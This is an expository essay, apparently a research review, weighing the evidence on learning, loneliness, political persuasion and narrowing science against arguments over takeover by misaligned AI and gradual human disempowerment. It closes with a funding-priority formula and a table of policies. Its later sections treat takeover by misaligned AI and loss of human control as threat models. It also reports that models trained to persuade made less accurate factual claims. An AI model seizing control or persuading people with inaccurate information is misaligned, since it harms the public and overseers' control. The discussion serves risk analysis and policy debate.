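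An assistant that only supplies answers can have the opposite effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the second, some participants could ask AI for help with 11 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
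|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI | 71% | 10% |
| Had AI and mostly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI and mostly asked for hints | 76% | 5% |

The difference in problems solved between everyone who had AI and everyone who did not was statistically significant, but the difference in problems skipped was not. Participants chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so less motivated people may have preferred answers. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody gained anything by solving a problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about students preparing for an important exam.

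Students can also learn from an ordinary chatbot that no teacher designed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who weren't on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI to explain things and faded among the 9 per cent of AI users who mainly had it write for them. That group was very small, and its members had chosen how to use AI.

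Contractor and Reyes kept study time almost equal, but at home students can stop as soon as they have an answer. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. A similar gap in answering times appeared on unsupervised placement tests but not on supervised ones.

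In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60 per cent right, they would now get about 53 per cent. Nobody recorded which students used AI, and the estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is only just statistically significant. But the pattern fits the experiments. AI can help students learn more per minute of study while also leading them to study less.

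A trial of 2,379 students at the University of Maryland seemed to show much greater harm, with access to an AI tutor lowering grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the tutor. Dependence on it could hardly have caused such a large fall.

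The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 students for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) and found that those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and critical thinking, though this may be because students who already disliked effort used AI more. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomised trial in which over 1,000 students completed an assignment. Being able to use ChatGPT improved their work in some ways, and being taught causal reasoning improved it in others. This suggests the two can work together, but better assignments don't prove that students think better without AI.

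### Chatbots and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused either change.

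In one study, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so ChatGPT may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

The random assignments give better evidence about cause, but they compare only different ways of using a chatbot. For the same amount of use, people who used a voice version were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

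Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and more than 70 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a partner for hours a day. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of longer-term use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no clear lasting benefit to psychological or social health.

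Under the two-question test, a person with few friends might reasonably endorse an evening conversation with a chatbot. The reliance becomes harmful if it replaces friendships the person wanted to keep, because those are hard to resume once the friends have moved on.

### Who controls a persuasive assistant

Assistants can also change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Training a model further for persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. If a model originally moved opinions by 10 points, a 51 per cent increase would raise that to about 15 points.

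The most effective methods worked by making models bring up more relevant information quickly. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that these methods also made the information less accurate. Personalising the arguments and using a larger model mattered less.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. In both studies, though, participants had agreed to have a conversation. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could use one too.

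These findings matter for human influence because elections are one of the main ways people get governments to serve their interests. A company or government could shift public opinion by retraining an assistant that millions already consult, without needing a more capable model. The people who controlled the training would then gain influence, so the danger is closer to concentration of power than to everyone losing control.

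### Scientists who gain while science narrows

AI may help individual scientists but harm science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 42 million articles (Brown, 2026, *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*), using a language model to identify AI use. Researchers who adopted AI published more, received more citations and advanced faster, but research that relied on AI covered a narrower range of questions.

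One possible reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people towards the same topics. The study can't rule out that ambitious researchers adopt AI early and would have chosen popular topics anyway. It covers specialised scientific software as well as chat assistants.

Experiments on writing give mixed results on whether AI assistance makes people's work more alike. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Anderson and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He, in which it did. But the essays in Contractor and Reyes's experiment were no more alike when students could use AI, even though AI had written more of the text.

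The two-question test does not easily detect a narrowing range of ideas. Every scientist might endorse using AI and be able to work without it, while the field stops asking some questions. Similarly, the newspaper closed after each resident made a sensible choice.

### When dependence reduces human influence

Much of the evidence on assistants concerns individual welfare. A lonely user or someone who regrets sending a message may be badly hurt, but this doesn't change other people's power to run the economy or the state. The rare severe cases in the Claude study also mostly concern individual welfare.

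When people with authority hand over their judgement, more people are affected. Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. They also argue that people working with AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with everyone. If people working with AI outcompete the others while putting less of their own judgement into the work, the economy could move away from what people value even though humans still hold the jobs. Their data don't test this, because we can't tell from a conversation how the work was used.

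Loss of skill affects human influence if it leaves too few people able to check AI or take over from it. Average skill can be a poor guide to whether enough of these people remain. A few remaining experts can train others, as in the earlier welfare agency example, but they can't sustain the skill if nobody new becomes an expert.

Beginners therefore matter most, and some of the evidence about them is worrying. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without AI, but not the work of junior lawyers. They also cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that software developers did substantially worse on a test without AI after using AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library. If companies also hire fewer beginners, as recent employment data suggest some may be doing, fewer people will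 have the chance to learn by practice.

These studies can't show that a whole society is losing the ability to produce experts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that records of AI use show people applying expertise they already have, but not whether they are building more. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and particular settings. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to tests they take without AI, and varying whether the assistant gives them answers, hints or feedback.

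## Whether the two problems compete, and how to rank them

Studies like those Fan proposes need money and researchers. A foundation could spend the same money on controlling very capable AI, and some people on each side of the debate think the other side already gets too much.

### The charge of distraction

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that warnings about a future superintelligence serve the companies that issue them, because they turn questions about worker surveillance and corporate accountability into philosophical puzzles and make the companies seem essential to protecting humanity. Meanwhile, handheld devices direct the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and people who label violent material for AI filters suffer psychological trauma. O'Sullivan thinks governments have followed the companies' lead. For example, an American executive order on AI placed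 its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make a more moderate case. They take long-term risks seriously and think research on present harms and research on future harms could in theory be useful to each other. They say this stops being true when funders treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now. They also point out that worrying about extinction hardly threatens a company's profits, because those profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it destroys humanity.

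The opposite complaint is that focusing on present harms distracts from the larger danger. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* criticises it for pushing aside the question of existential risk.

Both complaints assume that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction charge into steps. The charge is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment in AI, that would not necessarily make people ignore AI's harms.

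*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms* examines evidence from 2023, when warnings about extinction became prominent. That year's American executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. When internet searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about AI and copyright were 0.3 lower, but searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were 0.3 higher. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned existential risk. The essay's author, who works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, calls each piece of evidence weak and concludes that the real dispute is about how large the risks are.

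### What people worry about after reading the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

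Reading about existential threats from AI raised people's ratings of its capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than existential threats whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the warnings may have distracted people from present harms. Those who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

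This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment, but much weaker evidence about governments and foundations. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give both problems 8 out of 10, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulation.

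### Where the money and the laws have gone

Charitable funders give far more money to work on catastrophic risk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total.

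The best-known fund on the other side is much smaller. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten foundations plan to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on areas such as work, democracy and education. The first grants came to $18 million, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

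The comparison is rough because some of the money for AI safety goes to work on topics such as cyberattacks and the welfare of AI systems, and neither total includes what governments spend enforcing labour or privacy law. The gap also doesn't prove that one cause took money from the other. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, so its AI safety grants might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Researchers' time is harder to replace, and O'Sullivan may be right that the money attracts young academics who would have studied present harms.

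Legislators seem to have different priorities. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills in American states. About 21 per cent mainly concerned employment or high-risk automated decisions, while about 8 per cent concerned AI safety or the most capable models.

Few of these bills became law. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, 14 of them on companion chatbots. Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination had almost collapsed, and Colorado had greatly weakened its own law. Laws on the most capable models were not replacing it, since only Illinois was close to passing one. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups had opposed broad laws, arguing that they would hold back innovation and make the country less competitive. In these states, commercial opposition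 was a more visible obstacle to action on present harms than fear of superintelligence.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

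The ban fits poorly with O'Sullivan's theory, because warnings about superintelligence have produced a proposal that would stop the companies' most ambitious work. Sanders also shows that one politician can pursue both problems. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate in March, would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect jobs, civil rights and "the future of humanity".

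### A formula for ranking

Even if the two causes don't take resources from each other, someone with more money to give still has to decide where to send it. A common method multiplies three numbers:

Priority = probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the risk that extra effort removes

The last number has to refer to the same amount of effort for each problem, such as another $100 million. The figures below are invented. A loss of 1 means that humanity permanently loses its future.

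| Problem | Probability | Loss | Share removed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Gradual disempowerment, if neglect makes extra effort five times as effective | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Slow harm from which society recovers | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.00009 |

Takeover scores twice as high as gradual disempowerment if effort is equally effective against both. Gradual disempowerment scores two and a half times as high as takeover if few people work on it and the easiest improvements are still available. But if society would recover from gradual disempowerment, takeover scores about 22 times as high, even though gradual disempowerment is nearly certain.

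The formula ranks the next unit of effort, so the order can change as spending increases. Suppose the first $100 million removes 2 per cent of the takeover risk and the second $100 million removes only 1 per cent. The second $100 million then scores about 0.001, the same as the first $100 million spent on gradual disempowerment in the second row. A funder could think takeover is the bigger problem and still divide the money between the two.

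### Which numbers people dispute

Published estimates of the takeover risk vary moderately. Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI rose from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Sanders's data centre bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Using 5 to 20 per cent in the first row would give a priority of 0.001 to 0.004.

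There is much less agreement about the slow problem. In its profile of the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, 80,000 Hours gives no probability and calls the likelihood very uncertain. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment after alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment, which would mean a probability of 0.01 in the table. Extra effort on disempowerment would then have to be ten times as effective as extra effort against takeover to be equally worthwhile. By contrast, one participant in an online discussion of the original paper gave about 40 per cent to a category that included gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and about 10 per cent to direct takeover after precautions. Much of that difference may come from including power concentration in the category.

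The objections in the 80,000 Hours profile apply to different parts of the formula. If advanced AI helps people solve the problem, the probability is lower. If a world run by AI would be almost as good as one run by people, the loss is smaller. If nobody can find a good solution, the share removed is close to zero, however neglected the problem is. The profile mostly recommends more research, which makes sense when all three numbers are so uncertain.

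The probability also has to refer to a permanent loss of influence, the only kind that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts as existential. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that companies will hand most decisions to AI and still think there is only a 5 per cent chance that people could never take those decisions back. Using the 90 per cent in the formula with a loss of 1 would greatly overstate the danger.

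Müller and Spielkamp object to the whole method, which they say treats experts' guesses about unprecedented events as measured frequencies. It may also give more weight to dangers with a short, simple cause than to those that develop through many institutions. And if future generations count, even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh any present violation of human rights.

The objection about future generations doesn't affect the comparison between takeover and permanent disempowerment, because humanity would lose its future in either case, but it matters a great deal for the last row. If we count only losses to people alive today, a slow harm would tie with takeover once it made everyone's life about 2.2 per cent worse, since 0.90 × 0.022 × 0.10 is about 0.002. Someone who cares mainly about living people could therefore put present harms first without doubting the estimates of takeover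 risk.

The formula also leaves out obligations. Australia owed Robodebt's victims their money back even if the same sum would have prevented more harm elsewhere. The formula suits a foundation choosing between grants better than it suits a government deciding whether to obey its own law.

### Whether precaution avoids the guesswork

Under the precautionary principle, a decision-maker rejects any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm, which seems to avoid detailed calculation. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle may not restrain AI at all.

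It is difficult to decide what to count as one policy. Suppose a regulator rejects anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies propose 1,000 AI systems that each add a 0.01 per cent chance. The regulator would approve all of them. If the risks are independent, the systems together create about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which the regulator would have rejected in a single proposal.

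Vredenburgh points out that a single system adds little to either problem. One more automated office barely weakens society, and one slightly more capable model barely raises the chance of takeover. The principle doesn't settle whether a regulator should judge systems one by one or together, and she doubts that politicians will choose to judge them together, given how they have handled climate change. A regulator could limit the total risk, as some governments limit carbon emissions, but would need the same uncertain estimates that the formula requires.

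### Whether slow problems can wait

One argument for dealing with takeover first is that slow problems give warning, so people can postpone work on them until the damage becomes visible.

Vredenburgh's example of the banking system shows how slow damage can leave plenty of time to act but give little warning. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to prompt stricter rules. The system still seemed sound until reserves were so low that one shock could spread through it.

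Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to notice because its early stages may look like success. In the 80,000 Hours profile, a financial firm that adopts AI traders beats its competitors, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. People learn from each event to rely on AI more.

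Dangerous AI agents may attract attention sooner. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement of the proposed ban referred to the attack on Hugging Face. This fits Vredenburgh's view that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to make governments restrict dangerous AI. But she warns against relying on accidents. An accident would have to be serious enough to change policy but not so serious that it ended humanity, and a regulator who deliberately allowed it would be using the victims as a means to an end.

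Waiting also does harm if a problem becomes harder to fix. In the table, effort against neglected gradual disempowerment scores 0.005. If companies and governments became so dependent on AI that the same effort was only a fifth as effective, the score would fall to 0.001. The problem would be just as dangerous, but we would have missed the best opportunity to reduce it.

Vredenburgh recommends testing for weakness before anything breaks, much as central banks use stress tests to estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. One such test would be to run an agency without its software for a week. Until governments carry out such tests, a lack of visible harm is a poor reason to postpone work on slow problems.

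### How each problem could make the other worse

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day systems can magnify other existential risks, so the two problems may be connected even though the table separates them. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way this could happen: violations of rights weaken democracy, a weaker democracy coordinates less well, and a society that can't coordinate can't deal with an existential threat.

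Even a small effect of this kind could change the ranking. Suppose the slow harm in the last row is recoverable but, while it lasts, raises the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points. Removing a tenth of the harm would then also cut the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points. That is worth 0.002, as much as working on takeover directly and more than 20 times as much as reducing the slow harm for its own sake.

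Nobody has measured the 2 points, though, and the experiments on social media feeds give little reason to expect a large effect. The argument is stronger for harms to the institutions that would have to respond, such as a regulator losing the staff who could check a company's claims. It supports prioritising those harms, not every harm that algorithms cause.

Competition could worsen both problems. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. A company that believes this has a reason to shorten its safety tests. If its models improve faster as a result, other businesses have less time to decide which jobs and decisions they want people to keep.

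Concern about one problem can also help with the other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when people read about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. Opposition to data centres is one example. Brennen reports that dozens of American cities have paused data centre construction, and several states have passed laws to protect residents from higher electricity bills. If such limits spread, they could also slow the development of more capable AI, though companies might build elsewhere.

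### Where remedies overlap and conflict

Researchers have tried to bring the two sides together for years. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the divide was a mistake, partly because how people handle present systems will affect how well they handle later ones. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher suggested in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) that the assessment of a risk should be separated from the politics around it. For example, a company may exaggerate the risk of extinction to avoid regulation, but its motive doesn't show whether the danger is real.

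People who disagree about the risks sometimes want the same policy. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it and that countries could agree to limit the most dangerous research. The bill to ban superintelligence contains similar measures.

| Measure | Effect on the risk of takeover | Effect on slow harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Reveal dangerous behaviour earlier | Reveal harmful automated decisions, if the rules cover them |
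| A pause on the most capable AI | Gives researchers more time | Delays gradual disempowerment but leaves existing feeds and pricing software alone |
| Research on controlling AI's goals | Addresses the cause directly | Helps when a system manipulates people against its owner's wishes |
| The right to have a person review an automated decision | Very little | Makes errors easier to correct |
| Control of advanced AI by a few organisations | May make dangerous systems easier to contain | May concentrate power |
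| Handing major decisions to well-aligned AI | May help people manage other AI systems | May cause the loss of influence that people fear |

Measures that help with both problems can be a good choice even if they are not the best remedy for either, because they are useful whichever side is right. A reporting rule helps with both only if it is broad enough. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that defined an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control as well as major harm to civil liberties or labour markets. A rule limited to the most capable models would have missed Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic.

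The conflict is sharpest over the last measure in the table. Müller and Spielkamp quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who describe a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI and then "rely on it to solve our other problems". MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes sense in many cases, but that some challenges will come too early for such AI to help. For someone worried only about takeover, the hardest part is over by the time this reliance begins. Kulveit and colleagues think relying on AI this way could be how people lose control.

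A remedy for one problem can be worthwhile even if it makes the other worse. Suppose better alignment cuts the chance of takeover from 10 to 5 per cent, but people then trust AI so much that the chance of permanent gradual disempowerment rises from 5 to 8 per cent. If only one of the two can happen, the combined risk falls from 15 to 13 per cent. Governments could keep more of the benefit by letting AI advise on major decisions while preserving the staff, legal powers and working alternatives that people would need to overrule it.
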